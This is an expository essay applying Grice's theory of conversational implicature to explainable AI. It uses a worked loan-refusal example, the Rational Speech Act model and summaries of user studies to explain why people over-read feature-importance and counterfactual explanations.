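# Conversational Implicature and the Over-Reading of AI Explanations

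## Grice's theory, AI explanations, and what over-reading means

Conversational implicature is what a speaker means without saying it, when the listener can work it out by assuming the speaker is cooperative. The term comes from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), which grew out of lectures the British philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. On his account, listeners expect a speaker to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion needs. When a remark seems to fall short, they look for a further meaning that would meet those expectations.

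Explainable AI is the branch of computing research that tries to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. These explanations range from bar charts of the inputs that influenced the output to paragraphs of reasoning that a language model writes about its own answer. People often draw conclusions from them that the explanation does not contain and that its method could not establish. This looks much like the way listeners fill in an incomplete remark. If people are reasoning the same way in both cases, Grice's theory should predict which unsupported conclusions they draw, and his maxims should help designers decide what to add, leave out or rule out. If not, the errors have other causes, and better wording may do little to prevent them.

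### Saying and implicating

Grice begins with two people talking about a friend who has taken a job in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. With the last remark, the speaker has said only that the friend has so far stayed out of prison. He might have meant that the friend is likely to give in to temptation, or that the colleagues are treacherous, and the questioner may have to ask which. Grice coined the verb "implicate" and the noun "implicature" for this unstated meaning. He uses "say" in a sense closely tied to the conventional meaning of the words.

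Some implicatures come from the words themselves. In "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave," the word "therefore" commits the speaker to a link between the two facts. Grice calls these implicatures conventional and sets them aside. Conversational implicatures depend on general expectations about how people talk, so they are a plausible model for how people read a bar chart, which has no word like "therefore" to create the implicature.

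A speaker can say something true while implicating something false. In *Conversational Implicature*, Allott imagines that Amelia is offered chocolate cake and answers, "I'm on a diet". If she is on a diet but means to have the cake anyway, she has misled her host without lying. An explanation of an AI system could mislead in the same way even if every number in it is correct, and checking the numbers would not reveal the problem.

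### The Cooperative Principle and its maxims

All this rests on what Grice calls the Cooperative Principle, which says roughly that speakers should contribute what the conversation needs at that point, given its purpose. He sorts the more specific expectations into four groups, with names that echo Kant.

Under Grice's two maxims of Quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the exchange requires, and no more. Someone helping to mend a car who is asked for four screws should hand over four, not two or six. In the best-known conversational case, a tutor writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and says only that his English is good and his attendance regular. The reader knows that the tutor could say more, and that the tutor knows a hiring committee wants more, and so concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice had doubts about the second maxim, since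 too much information may only waste time. But he noticed that surplus detail can also mislead, because hearers assume it is there for a reason. Designers who add material to an explanation to prevent misreadings may therefore cause new ones.

Quality is a general demand to try to speak truly. Its two maxims are not to say what you believe to be false and not to say what you lack adequate evidence for. Listeners expect speakers to follow them, much as a cook who needs sugar expects not to be handed salt. When a man whose friend has just betrayed him says "X is a fine friend" to people who know the story, they can see that he does not believe it, and they take him to mean the opposite. Quality can also conflict with Quantity. Suppose a man helping to plan a trip is asked where an acquaintance lives and answers "Somewhere in the South of France". His companion needs a more exact answer, but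 he most likely could not give one without guessing, so he implicates that he does not know the town.

Relation has a single maxim, which is to be relevant. Someone mixing a cake, for example, does not want a book at that moment, however good it is. Grice admitted that the maxim hid a number of problems he found very hard.

Manner concerns how a speaker says something. Its general maxim is to be perspicuous, and its specific maxims are to avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief and be orderly. A reviewer who writes that Miss X produced "a series of sounds that corresponded closely with the score" of a song, instead of writing that she sang it, implies that the performance was dreadful.

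The maxims are worded as instructions to speakers, but Allott explains that in the theory they mainly serve hearers, who can presume that speakers are following them because rational people who want to communicate mostly will. "Be as informative as required" can therefore be advice to someone giving an explanation or a hypothesis about what the audience expects, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

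Speakers sometimes fail to follow the maxims. They may opt out ("my lips are sealed"), or flout a maxim so openly that the listener looks for a hidden point, as with the tutor's letter. They may also break a maxim quietly, and Grice observes that they are then liable to mislead. Quiet violations are the worrying kind in AI explanations, because a chart that leaves out something important usually looks just like one that doesn't.

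### Two tests for an implicature

For Grice, an implicature counts as conversational only if the listener can work it out. The listener may grasp it immediately, but there must be an argument that could replace the intuition. For example, a passer-by tells a motorist who has run out of petrol that there is a garage round the corner. The argument runs as follows.

1. The passer-by said that there is a garage round the corner.
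2. Nothing suggests that he has stopped being cooperative.
3. His remark would be irrelevant unless he thought the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell.
4. He knows that the motorist can see this.
5. He has done nothing to stop the motorist from thinking it.
6. So he intends the motorist to think it, or is at least willing to let him, and has implicated it.

A listener works out what the speaker implies from the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the belief that both parties share all of these.

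The other test is cancellation. A speaker can take back an implicature without contradicting herself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she says "I have to work", which normally means no. If she had added that she might be able to leave early, she would no longer have implied that she wasn't going, though she would still have said that she had to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives a more formal example, in which the speaker says he does not mean to imply any reason to doubt that he sees something red. Context can also cancel an implicature without the speaker adding anything. "Some athletes smoke" ordinarily suggests that not all of them do, but it doesn't if everyone present knows that the speaker has no idea about the rest.

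Neither test is foolproof, as Allott notes, and the first has an important weakness. People who say that some athletes smoke commonly implicate that not all do, since "all" would have been more informative and they did not use it. By the same reasoning, they should also implicate that it is false that several do, since "several" is more informative than "some" too, but nobody hears it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this problem overgeneration. The derivation looks convincing because everyone knew the answer beforehand. So a Gricean derivation of a user's mistake is weak evidence that the user reasoned that way. Cancellation provides stronger evidence. If a false conclusion rests on an assumption about what the explainer would have mentioned, a plain statement that the explainer left things out should weaken that conclusion.

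### Five kinds of AI explanation

A feature-importance explanation gives each of a model's inputs a number for its contribution, either to a single prediction (a local explanation) or to the model's predictions in general (a global explanation). In several popular local methods, the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for that prediction and its average output.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have produced a different output. For example, the model would have approved the loan if the applicant had one fewer late payment. Other changes may also have led to approval, and some may be easier to make.

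An ICE (individual conditional expectation) curve plots how the prediction for one case changes as a single input varies and the rest stay fixed. For a borrower, it could show the model's score at every level of income. It does not show what happens when other inputs change along with income, as they often do.

Written reasoning is text in which a language model sets out steps towards its answer in ordinary sentences. Its faithfulness is how closely those steps match the process that produced the answer. Written reasoning can be clear, sensible and even correct about the subject and still have low faithfulness.

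A feature label is a short description, such as "names of rivers", of what a neuron or other internal feature of a model responds to. Researchers, or models they use, often write the label after examining inputs that strongly activate the feature. Most readers of these labels are specialists who want to know how a model works.

These methods differ greatly in form and in scope, which is the set of conclusions a method can support. An ICE curve, for example, can show what the model would predict at a higher income, which a local feature-importance chart cannot show.

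### A refused loan

Suppose a lender's model scores loan applicants. The average score is 52, and an applicant needs 50 to get a loan. One applicant scores 31. The lender sends her a local feature-importance chart with two bars, income (−10) and late payments (−6). The chart omits the model's four other inputs, which contributed −5, −5, +3 and +2. The two bars shown account for the drop from 52 to 36, and the four omitted inputs together lower the score by another 5, to 31.

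The chart shows only that, relative to the average, this applicant's income lowered her score by 10 points and her late payments lowered it by 6. She may well infer more than that.

She may conclude that nothing else mattered. This is a completeness inference, the assumption that anything the explanation leaves out is unimportant or nonexistent. It is badly wrong here, because the omitted inputs moved her score by a total of 15 points, counting both increases and decreases, compared with 16 for the two visible inputs. Their net effect is small only because some raised the score and others lowered it. Two of them lowered it by nearly as much as the late payments did. Without the two visible deductions, her score would be 47, and the lender would still refuse her.

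The chart divides up the gap between her score and the average. It doesn't show what the model would output at any other income. She may conclude that raising her income will help, and she may be right, but she can't infer it from the chart. The model may ignore income below some threshold that a modest rise would not reach. An ICE curve for income would show whether a rise would help, at least with everything else about her held constant.

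Or she may conclude that income matters most for everyone, though a local explanation gives no evidence of that. For the next applicant, income might add points while a short credit history leads to rejection.

Each of these is an over-reading, a conclusion that the explanation does not state and that its method cannot support. If she concluded that her income hurt her more than her late payments did, that would be an ordinary and correct inference, because the two numbers on the chart support it even though no caption states it. An over-reading can also be true. If a higher income would in fact bring approval, she has guessed correctly, but she did not learn it from the chart. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of how people reason about information outside an explanation's scope, reports that earlier research has consistently found users' interpretations differing from what an explanation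 was meant to convey. The intended meaning can itself differ from what the method supports. If a designer intends a message that the method does not support, a user who takes it exactly as intended is still over-reading.

Two of the applicant's three conclusions fit the maxims fairly easily. By the maxim of Quantity, the lender should have told her as much as she needed to know, so she can infer that whatever it left out did not matter. By the maxim of Relation, an explanation addressed to someone who wants a loan should bear on how to get one. The conclusion about everyone is harder to derive from the maxims. She could reach it just by generalising from this one case, without assuming anything about a speaker.

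### Conclusions that nobody meant to convey

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a speaker who implicates something expresses a belief in a certain way, while a hearer who infers something acquires a belief. Hearers infer many things that no speaker implicated. Allott points out that a listener may gather from a voice alone where someone comes from or what mood she is in. To implicate something, a speaker must mean to convey it openly, so intending the hearer to infer it is not enough. An employee who fakes a croak so that his boss will send him home wants the boss to infer that he is ill, but he has not implicated it, because he does not want the boss to recognize that intention.

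So if no one at the lender meant to tell the applicant that nothing else mattered, that conclusion is her own inference, not an implicature of the chart. The case is less clear if the designers had watched test users draw the same conclusion and released the chart anyway. The last step of Grice's schema covers a speaker who is "at least willing to allow me to think" something, and these designers come close to that. On Allott's stricter condition, the conclusion would still not count as an implicature.

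The verdict matters little for explaining over-reading, because the Gricean proposal concerns the hearer's reasoning. The applicant may reason just as she would about a tutor's letter, assuming that someone chose these two bars with her needs in mind, even if they appear only because a program keeps the two largest contributions and discards the rest. Her reasoning would then be sound in form but mistaken about the speaker. Whether people actually make this assumption about a machine's output is an empirical question.

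### How the maxims reached explainable AI

The link between Grice and explanation comes from social psychology. Philosophers of explanation had mostly avoided the topic of conversation. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) observes that psychologists have drawn heavily on philosophy, while philosophers have been slower to draw on psychology. In 1990 the psychologist Denis Hilton argued that causal explanation is a form of conversation, because someone explains something to someone, and so must follow the rules of conversation. In his account, the explainer first diagnoses the cause and then takes on the social task of closing a gap in another person's knowledge.

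*A conversational model of causal explanation* (Hilton, 1991) restated the view, using the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as an example. Suppose someone who knows nothing about rockets asks why it exploded and is told that the weather was cold. The answer will not seem relevant until she learns that rubber rings sealed the booster rockets and that rubber stiffens in the cold. If she already knows about the weather, then under Quantity the answer should include something she does not know, such as the poor performance of the seals. Under Manner, it should avoid the term "O-rings". Under Quality, the unstated causal links must be true as well as the stated cause. Investigators at one stage blamed the cold because ice might have punctured the orbiter's skin, dropped that idea, and later blamed the cold again because of its effect on the seals. The safest answer would have been "something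 about the booster rocket", but it would have been close to useless.

Hilton backed the model with experiments on what makes people rate an explanation highly. Suppose a watch breaks when a hammer hits it. "Because the hammer hit it" seems a good explanation until one learns that this was a routine factory test, and then a fault in the glass seems a better one. Hilton found that this added context did not lower people's belief that the hammer broke the watch, but they thought the hammer was less informative and less relevant to cite. This is good evidence that listeners judge explanations by more than their truth. But Hilton did not ask participants what else they had concluded from an explanation, and over-reading concerns those further conclusions.

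The idea reached computing largely through the work of Tim Miller. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) reviewed the reading list for a workshop on the subject and found that 11 of the 17 relevant papers cited no behavioural research on how people explain things. They recommended Grice's maxims as "a useful set of objective criteria" for charts as well as text. Miller (2018) makes a fuller case in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey that drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. It argues that a good visual explanation obeys the maxims just as a good spoken one does. It also reports that people expect an explanation to select one or two causes of an event, and rarely if ever expect the complete cause. The applicant in the loan example, if she knows this, may therefore conclude only that nothing else was worth mentioning.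 That is a weaker conclusion than "nothing else counted", but it is equally wrong in her case.

Hilton and Miller both treat the maxims mostly as a standard for the explainer. Hilton claims that a good explanation satisfies them, and Miller that an explaining machine should. Some of the supporting evidence is also about explainers. In one study that Miller describes, participants explaining why a boy named George had committed an assault after a school fight chose causes that they believed their listener did not yet know. In the survey's two-paragraph section on implicature, Miller tells designers to keep in mind what people could infer from an explanation, "both correctly and incorrectly", but gives no method for finding out.

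Hilton does consider hearers, arguing in *The social context of reasoning* that the social rules of communication require them to go beyond the information in a message. If he is right, over-reading may be a sensible habit applied in the wrong setting rather than carelessness. The most telling experiments in Miller's survey come from Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who told people that a student named David studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Adding irrelevant details about David made the predictions less extreme, apparently because people assumed the details were there for a reason. The effect disappeared when the researchers told another group that the details came at random from David's history.

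That design removes the assumption of a cooperative speaker but keeps the information the same, which is nearly what a test of the Gricean account of AI explanations needs. However, the study concerned a student's grades and used material that human experimenters had put together. It also examined the effect of saying too much, whereas the loan applicant's problem is a chart that shows too little. A designer can follow Hilton's and Miller's advice fully, choosing two true and relevant bars and labelling them clearly, and still not know what the applicant will conclude about the other four.

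## How a listener works out what an explanation leaves unsaid

Spelling out the applicant's reasoning, and what each step assumes, helps predict what she will conclude about the inputs left out. A sentence is easier to analyse than a chart, so suppose the lender writes only that it refused her application because of her income. She knows that lenders also look at late payments, and she has had a few. She concludes that the late payments didn't count against her.

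### Grice's steps applied to a refusal

The lender's words do not rule out a second cause. The lender could have also mentioned late payments without contradicting itself, so her conclusion can be cancelled. If she reached it the way Grice describes, she could support it with an argument like this one.

1. The lender said that my income led to the refusal.
2. Nothing suggests that the lender has stopped being cooperative.
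3. I wanted to know why it refused me, so a second reason would be relevant, and naming it would take only a few more words.
4. The lender knows whether my late payments counted.
5. If they had counted, a cooperative lender would have mentioned them. So it must think that they did not.
6. It can see that I will reason this way, and it has done nothing to stop me.
7. So it intends me to think that my late payments did not count, or is at least willing to let me think so.

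Each premise could be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that speakers often have other goals, which it lists as one of the problems for theories like Grice's. A lender may keep its letters short to save staff time or avoid arguments, in which case she can infer much less from its silence about late payments.

John Stuart Mill saw in 1867 that this kind of inference needs a premise about what the speaker knows. *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes his remark that "I saw some of your children today" suggests "not all of them" only if the speaker must have known whether he had seen them all. Without the premise that the lender knows whether late payments counted, the applicant can conclude only that the lender was in no position to say that they did.

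Some conclusions need no such argument. In an example from *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Bob asks Alice why she is so tanned, and she says that she was just in Rome. He can conclude from her causal claim and what he knows about tans that it was sunny there, because otherwise the trip would not have caused the tan. He might also conclude that she did not visit a tanning salon. Her claim doesn't imply this, so he has to consider why she gave this answer rather than another. The applicant has to do the same to reach her conclusion about late payments.

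### Putting numbers on the inference

Grice's argument concludes either that the speaker implied something or that they didn't, although a real listener can be more or less sure. It also doesn't specify which other remarks the listener should compare with the one she heard. The Rational Speech Act model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, makes both the listener's degree of certainty and the alternative remarks explicit. It describes three idealised people: a literal listener, a speaker who anticipates how the literal listener will react, and a pragmatic listener who reasons about that speaker.

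The literal listener hears a message *m*, discards every state of the world *w* in which it is false, and otherwise keeps her earlier beliefs:

L₀(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × True(m, w)

True(m, w) is 1 if message m is true in state w and 0 if it is false. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1.

The speaker knows the true state and prefers messages that would lead the literal listener to believe in it:

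S(m | w) ∝ exp(α × (log L₀(w | m) − Cost(m)))

The number α is the speaker's rationality. When it is high, she nearly always picks the best message, and when it is low, she often picks a worse one. The cost term covers the effort of producing and understanding a message. Much of the research using the model has focused on speakers like this one, who care only about passing on information.

The pragmatic listener asks how likely the speaker would have been to choose this message in each state:

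L₁(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × S(m | w)

In the refusal, either income alone mattered or both income and late payments did, and the applicant initially thinks these are equally likely. The lender can say "income", which is true in both cases, or "income and late payments", which is true only if both mattered. Rationality is 1 and neither message has a cost.

A literal listener who hears "income" learns nothing about late payments and gives each state a probability of 1/2. If she hears the longer message, she is certain that both mattered.

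With these settings the exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the speaker picks each message in proportion to the probability the literal listener would give the truth after hearing it. If income alone mattered, the speaker must say "income", since the longer message would be false. If both mattered, "income" has weight 1/2 and the longer message has weight 1, so the speaker says only "income" with probability (1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.

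When the pragmatic listener hears "income", she gives the state in which income alone mattered a weight of 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, and the state in which both mattered a weight of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. After rescaling, she gives income alone a probability of 3/4.

Let *s* be the chance that the speaker says only "income" when both factors mattered. If the two possibilities start out equally likely, the listener should give income alone a probability of 1/(1 + s). A more rational speaker has a lower *s*. At a rationality of 2, *s* is 1/5 and the probability is 5/6. As rationality rises further, the probability approaches 1, which is the certainty of Grice's argument. If the longer message has a cost of about 0.7, *s* rises from 1/5 to 1/2 and the probability falls to 2/3.

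Suppose the explanation comes from a program that always prints exactly one feature, and prints income in both cases. Then *s* is 1, and the correct probability for income alone is 1/2. The applicant learns nothing about late payments from the word "income". If she still reasons as though a speaker had chosen not to give the longer message, she will assign 3/4 to income alone, and the difference between 3/4 and 1/2 is over-reading.

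The right answer depends on the program's rule, which users seldom know. Many programs that print one feature choose the one that contributed most. If late payments contribute more than income in half of the cases where both matter, then *s* is 1/2, and seeing "income" justifies 2/3. The applicant's 3/4 would still be an over-reading, but a smaller one.

Her starting beliefs matter too. Suppose she knows that lenders usually weigh several things, and at first thinks it four times as likely that both features mattered as that income alone did. If she reads the one-feature explanation as a speaker's choice, she will raise the probability of income alone to 3/7, or about 43%, when the right answer is still the 20% she started with. So a user can over-read an explanation a good deal without coming to believe the false conclusion that income alone mattered. A study that only asked her which was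 more likely would miss the over-reading.

In the model, most of this inference also doesn't depend on cooperation. Suppose a speaker with no wish to be helpful picks at random among the true messages. When both factors mattered, this speaker says only "income" half the time, so the listener should assign a probability of 2/3 to income alone having mattered. That is two thirds of the way from 1/2 to 3/4, and it comes from the fact that the speaker could have said something else. Only the remaining third comes from assuming that the speaker was trying to inform her.

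### What people infer from "E because C"

The model describes an ideal listener. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022) tested real listeners. They start with the example of a flatmate, Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, but you have forgotten which. She tells you that she got in because she passed anatomy. Most people will guess that anatomy was her weak subject, though she hasn't said so.

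The guess makes sense because people choose which causes to cite in a fairly regular way. Earlier research found that they tend to cite the abnormal cause when an outcome needed two causes, and the normal one when either would have been enough. A listener who shares these habits can reason back from the cited cause. If she knows how the causes combined, she can infer whether the cited one was normal, and if she knows which cause was normal, she can infer how they combined.

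For the first experiment, Kirfel and colleagues recruited 210 people online and kept the 154 who passed comprehension checks. Some watched animations in which two billiard balls headed for a third. Each had to get past a blocker, and one blocker let a ball through 80% of the time and the other 20%. Others watched two employees enter an office with a motion detector after their boss had told one of them to stay away. The abnormal event was therefore unlikely in the first version and forbidden in the second. For some participants the outcome needed both events, and for others either was enough.

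Participants first chose the explanation they themselves would give. When both events were necessary, 89% cited the abnormal one, compared with 32% when either was enough. They then learned that a fictional participant, Ben, had seen a similar scene and cited one of the two events. They could see how the causes combined but not which event had been abnormal, and they used a slider to say which scene Ben had watched.

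The second experiment, which retained 143 of its 213 participants, reversed the task. Participants were told whether Ben had cited the normal or the abnormal event, and had to work out whether the outcome had needed both. When they chose which event to cite themselves, their choices were much like those in the first experiment, with 87% citing the abnormal event when both events were necessary and 33% when either was enough.

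These percentages predict what listeners will infer. If the two structures were equally likely beforehand and Ben cites the abnormal event, the probability that the outcome needed both events is 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33), or 72.5%. The table gives the results of the same calculation for all four conditions.

| What listeners knew | What they judged | Mean rating (0–100) | Prediction from speakers' choices |
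|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome needed both events | Cited event was abnormal | 84.58 | 89 |
| Either event was enough | Cited event was abnormal | 41.42 | 32 |
| Ben cited the abnormal event | Outcome needed both | 74.07 | 72.5 |
| Ben cited the normal event | Outcome needed both | 27.25 | 16 |

All four averages fall on the predicted side of the midpoint. The effects are large, with a partial eta squared of 0.32 in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with the experimental change, after setting aside variation due to the other factors. Whether "abnormal" meant unlikely or forbidden made no difference to these inferences.

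The predictions fit the ratings slightly less well than Kirfel and colleagues report. They give 27.5% as the prediction for the last row, which would match the ratings almost exactly, but the prediction calculated from their own percentages is 0.13 / (0.13 + 0.67), or about 16%. So in three of the four conditions, listeners moved in the right direction but not as far as an ideal listener would. The inference was weakest when either event was enough, with an average rating of 41, not far from "unsure".

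Participants seem to have asked themselves what they would have said. In the second experiment, 80 of the 143 had themselves followed the usual pattern, citing the abnormal event when both were needed and the normal one otherwise. Their average rating differed by 59 points depending on which event Ben cited, compared with 31 points for the 44 who had cited the abnormal event every time. If the loan applicant reasons this way, she will ask whether *she* would have mentioned late payments, and the answer may have nothing to do with how the program works.

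Ben had picked one of two statements at an experimenter's request and was not talking to anyone. Participants had just faced the same choice, so they needed to assume only that he used "because" as they would, not that he intended them to infer anything. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people reason from what a speaker could have said instead, but weaker evidence for the rest of Grice's argument. The inferences were also mostly sensible, since people do cite causes in the way participants assumed. Kirfel and colleagues expect listeners to stop inferring the structure if they know that a speaker always cites abnormal events, whatever the structure is. They did not test this, but someone reading the output of a program with a fixed rule is in a similar situation.

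Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024) examined what happens when an explainer doesn't share the listener's habits in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*. Their 298 participants tried to work out the hidden rule of a game. In each round, one ball was drawn from each of four urns, A to D. The round was won if the ball from C was coloured, or if the balls from A and D were both coloured. Coloured balls were common in A, rare in D, and in between in B and C. Everyone saw the same ten rounds and then predicted the result of all 16 possible draws.

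One group saw no explanations. The second read explanations citing the causes that two models of human judgment rated as most important. The third read explanations citing other causes that had played a part. For example, after a winning round with coloured balls from A and C, the second group read that they had won because of C, and the third group read that they had won because of A and C.

| Explanations shown | Participants | Mean score out of 16 |
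|---|---|---|
| Causes people would normally cite | 97 | 12.76 |
| None | 103 | 11.93 |
| Other contributing causes | 98 | 11.01 |

The differences were less than a point in each direction, though both were statistically significant. Even the better scores did not require finding the full rule, since "C wins", which many participants settled on, gets 14 of the 16 draws right. The third group's result bears directly on AI explanations because people who were given real causes did worse than people given no explanation. Nobody had told them that these explanations were chosen in an unusual way, so they had good reason to read them as ordinary ones. A feature-importance program also picks causes by a formula, which may not pick the causes a person would.

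Some of the participants' errors may have come from plain confusion rather than misplaced assumptions about the speaker. Navarre and colleagues built a computer model of an ideal learner who takes every explanation to be a normal human choice. With the unusual explanations, the model's most probable rule scored 10.6 on average, compared with 14 with no explanations. But the average score across all the model's rules, weighted by their probability, was slightly higher with the unusual explanations than with none (10.36 against 10.00).

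### Scoring an explanation by the decisions it leads to

People usually want an explanation for a purpose. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* builds this into the model by replacing the purely informative speaker with one who wants the listener to act well. The listener has a set of possible actions, and each action has a payoff in each state of the world. The score of an explanation is the gain it brings her:

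Goodness(m, w) = expected payoff in w after hearing m − expected payoff in w without it

The formula uses the pragmatic listener, so the score covers what she reads into the message as well as its literal meaning.

In one example, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday and wonders whether that contributed. He can apologise for the lateness alone or for both, and the right apology is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Alice has time to give only one reason, and says that Charlie is cross because Bob was late.

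Bob learns nothing new from the literal meaning of Alice's remark. But if the birthday had mattered too, a helpful Alice would have mentioned it, because that was the fact that would change his apology. So he concludes that it did not matter, makes the right apology and gets a payoff of 1. Without an explanation he would have had to guess, with an expected payoff of 0, so Alice's remark scores 1.

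If the birthday did matter and Alice gives the same answer anyway, her remark is still true, but Bob makes the wrong apology and gets −1. The explanation therefore scores −1, and he would have done better without it. Similarly, if the applicant's income and late payments both counted but the program prints only income, she may try to raise her income and keep paying late.

Two explanations can also be equally informative but differ in value. Suppose Bob is deciding whether to replace his thatched roof, and he asks why a neighbour's thatched house burned down during a drought. He considers four causal structures possible and equally likely, and the answers "because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" each rule out one of them. But only the first lets him conclude for certain that keeping his roof would be a mistake.

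Often the speaker does not know what the listener has to decide. In that case, the paper assumes that the listener wants to be able to change the outcome, and scores each cause by how often altering it would change the outcome. This fits the habits that Kirfel and colleagues found. When both balls have to get through, guaranteeing the unlikely one raises the chance of the outcome from 0 to 80%, while guaranteeing the likely one raises it only to 20%. When either ball is enough, the likely one makes the bigger difference. People thus tend to cite the cause that would be most useful to change.

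Listeners who expect this will hear an explanation partly as advice. That would explain why the applicant believes a higher income will help, even though the program picked income for the size of its contribution and not because changing it would work.

The score has limits as a guide for designers. The examples assume a speaker who knows the whole causal situation and wants only to help the listener, and a lender may meet neither condition. The paper also reports no new experiments. It supports the model by showing that familiar features of good explanations follow from it without extra rules. But the paper does show clearly how a true explanation can be worse than none, and a designer who knew what users would infer could calculate when this happens. Some researchers have gone further and trained programs to choose explanations using a model of the listener.

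### Four predictions for AI explanations

If users read AI explanations this way, four things should change how much they over-read the same explanation. Each changes *s*, the chance that the explainer would have mentioned only income when both inputs counted.

Users should draw more from an omission when the explainer could easily have included the missing item. Someone who has seen the lender's program produce charts with six bars should conclude more from a two-bar chart than someone who has only seen charts with two bars. If a user learns that the display has room for only one factor, her confidence that nothing else mattered should fall from 3/4 towards 1/2. Many charts also cannot show that two inputs matter only in combination, and a user who understands this should conclude nothing from the absence of a bar for the combination.

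A listener's inferences should also depend on whether the explainer chose the content to suit the case. A user who learns that the program prints "income" on every refusal should stop treating the word as evidence about late payments. If she learns that it prints whichever factor contributed most, she can still conclude that income contributed most, but not that late payments contributed nothing. Experiments can test this by giving people the same explanation and varying what they believe about its source.

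How users interpret an omission should also depend on what they think the explainer knows. Suppose the applicant thinks there is only an even chance that the explainer could tell whether late payments counted. If it couldn't tell, it would have said only "income" in either case. That raises *s* from 1/3 to 2/3, and she should now give income alone a probability of 3/5. People who think a system fully understands its own workings should therefore over-read its omissions the most. If so, making an explanation look more authoritative could make it more misleading, even if its content stays the same.

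Finally, how much a listener over-reads an explanation should depend on the question asked. If the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", late payments belong in the answer, and leaving them out suggests that they did not count. If she asks "Did my income count against me?", the lender can answer fully without mentioning late payments, so she should infer little from the omission. If she asks what she would have to change, she should infer a good deal from it and be more inclined to take the answer as advice.

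This prediction best distinguishes Grice's account from its rivals. None of the four changes should affect someone who ignores whatever is not on the screen. Someone who thinks the program picks true statements at random should still take account of what it could have shown, how it picks and what information it has. But she would have no reason to change her conclusion when the question changes, because a random choice does not depend on the question.

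## What users infer from the features an explanation names and omits

Several research groups have measured how often people over-read explanations like the loan applicant's chart. They recorded which conclusions people drew from which explanations, which is enough to check whether Grice's maxims would have predicted the errors. But none set out to test Grice's theory or varied what users believed about an explanation's source, so their results can't show that users treated the explanation as a speaker's remark.

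### Easy explanations and confident mistakes

The broadest count comes from Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 people in the UK, nearly four in five of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants read about a home health system that rates a person's risk of a chronic disease as high or low, and each saw four explanations of its predictions:

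- a global feature-importance chart, with a bar for each input's importance to the model overall;
- a decision surface, which plots how one patient's prediction changes as two inputs vary and the others stay fixed;
- a counterfactual, such as a sentence telling a patient that she would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index (BMI) of 29;
- the model's architecture, meaning the whole model laid out on the page.

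Each explanation concerned a different disease and patient, so participants could not carry facts from one to the next. For about half of them, the model was a decision tree, which works through a branching series of questions. For the rest, it was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Explanations of such simple models can be exactly right, so inaccurate explanations do not account for the errors.

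Participants judged two statements about each explanation as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a decision surface shows whether raising a patient's glucose to 135 would change her result, but not whether BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven inputs, so the right answer to the second statement was "cannot infer".

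| Explanation | Correct on the answerable statement | Correct on the unanswerable statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | about 27% |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the study's regression coefficients. Random guessing would get a third of the answers right, so participants did worse than guessing on the unanswerable statement for three of the four explanations. This is partly because they seldom chose "cannot infer". On average they chose it fewer than two times in eight. They chose it for about 28% of the unanswerable statements and 19% of the answerable ones, so they could barely tell the two kinds apart.

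Understanding an explanation did little to keep people from over-reading it. People who did well on the answerable statements did no better than others on the unanswerable ones. A background in science or technology was associated with better scores on the answerable statements but made no significant difference on the unanswerable ones. More education was associated with slightly better scores on both.

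Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For all four explanations, those who answered the answerable statements correctly were more confident than those who got them wrong. On the unanswerable statements, those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly chose "cannot infer". That difference was significant for feature importance and model architecture, but not for decision surfaces or counterfactuals. Some participants may have chosen "cannot infer" simply because they felt unsure, which could partly explain the difference.

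Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand best are also the most misleading. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table, because the unanswerable statements differed between explanations. In the decision-tree version, the statement for feature importance was that a higher BMI and age would raise the predicted risk of diabetes. Many people already believe that and could have marked it true without getting it from the chart. The fairest comparison is between the decision surface and the counterfactual, which had identical unanswerable statements in the decision-tree version. People saw the limits of the counterfactual more often and found it harder to understand, so this one good comparison supports the conclusion.

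### Nine people reason aloud

The interviews in *Explanation Navigator*, from September 2026, show how people arrive at such answers. Three of the same researchers spoke with nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. They used the case of Alex, who needed a score of 50 to get a higher credit limit but received 31 from the model.

Participants saw a local feature-importance chart, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves, one at a time. For each, they said which three inputs had mattered most, whether a particular input had helped or hurt Alex, what would happen if it increased, and what he could change to reach 50. They also explained how they reached each answer. None of the three explanations can answer all four questions, but participants rarely said so.

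| Explanation | Conclusion it could not support | People who drew it (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | How the score would move if an input increased | 4 |
| Feature importance | What Alex should change | 3 |
| Counterfactual | Which inputs mattered most | 7 |
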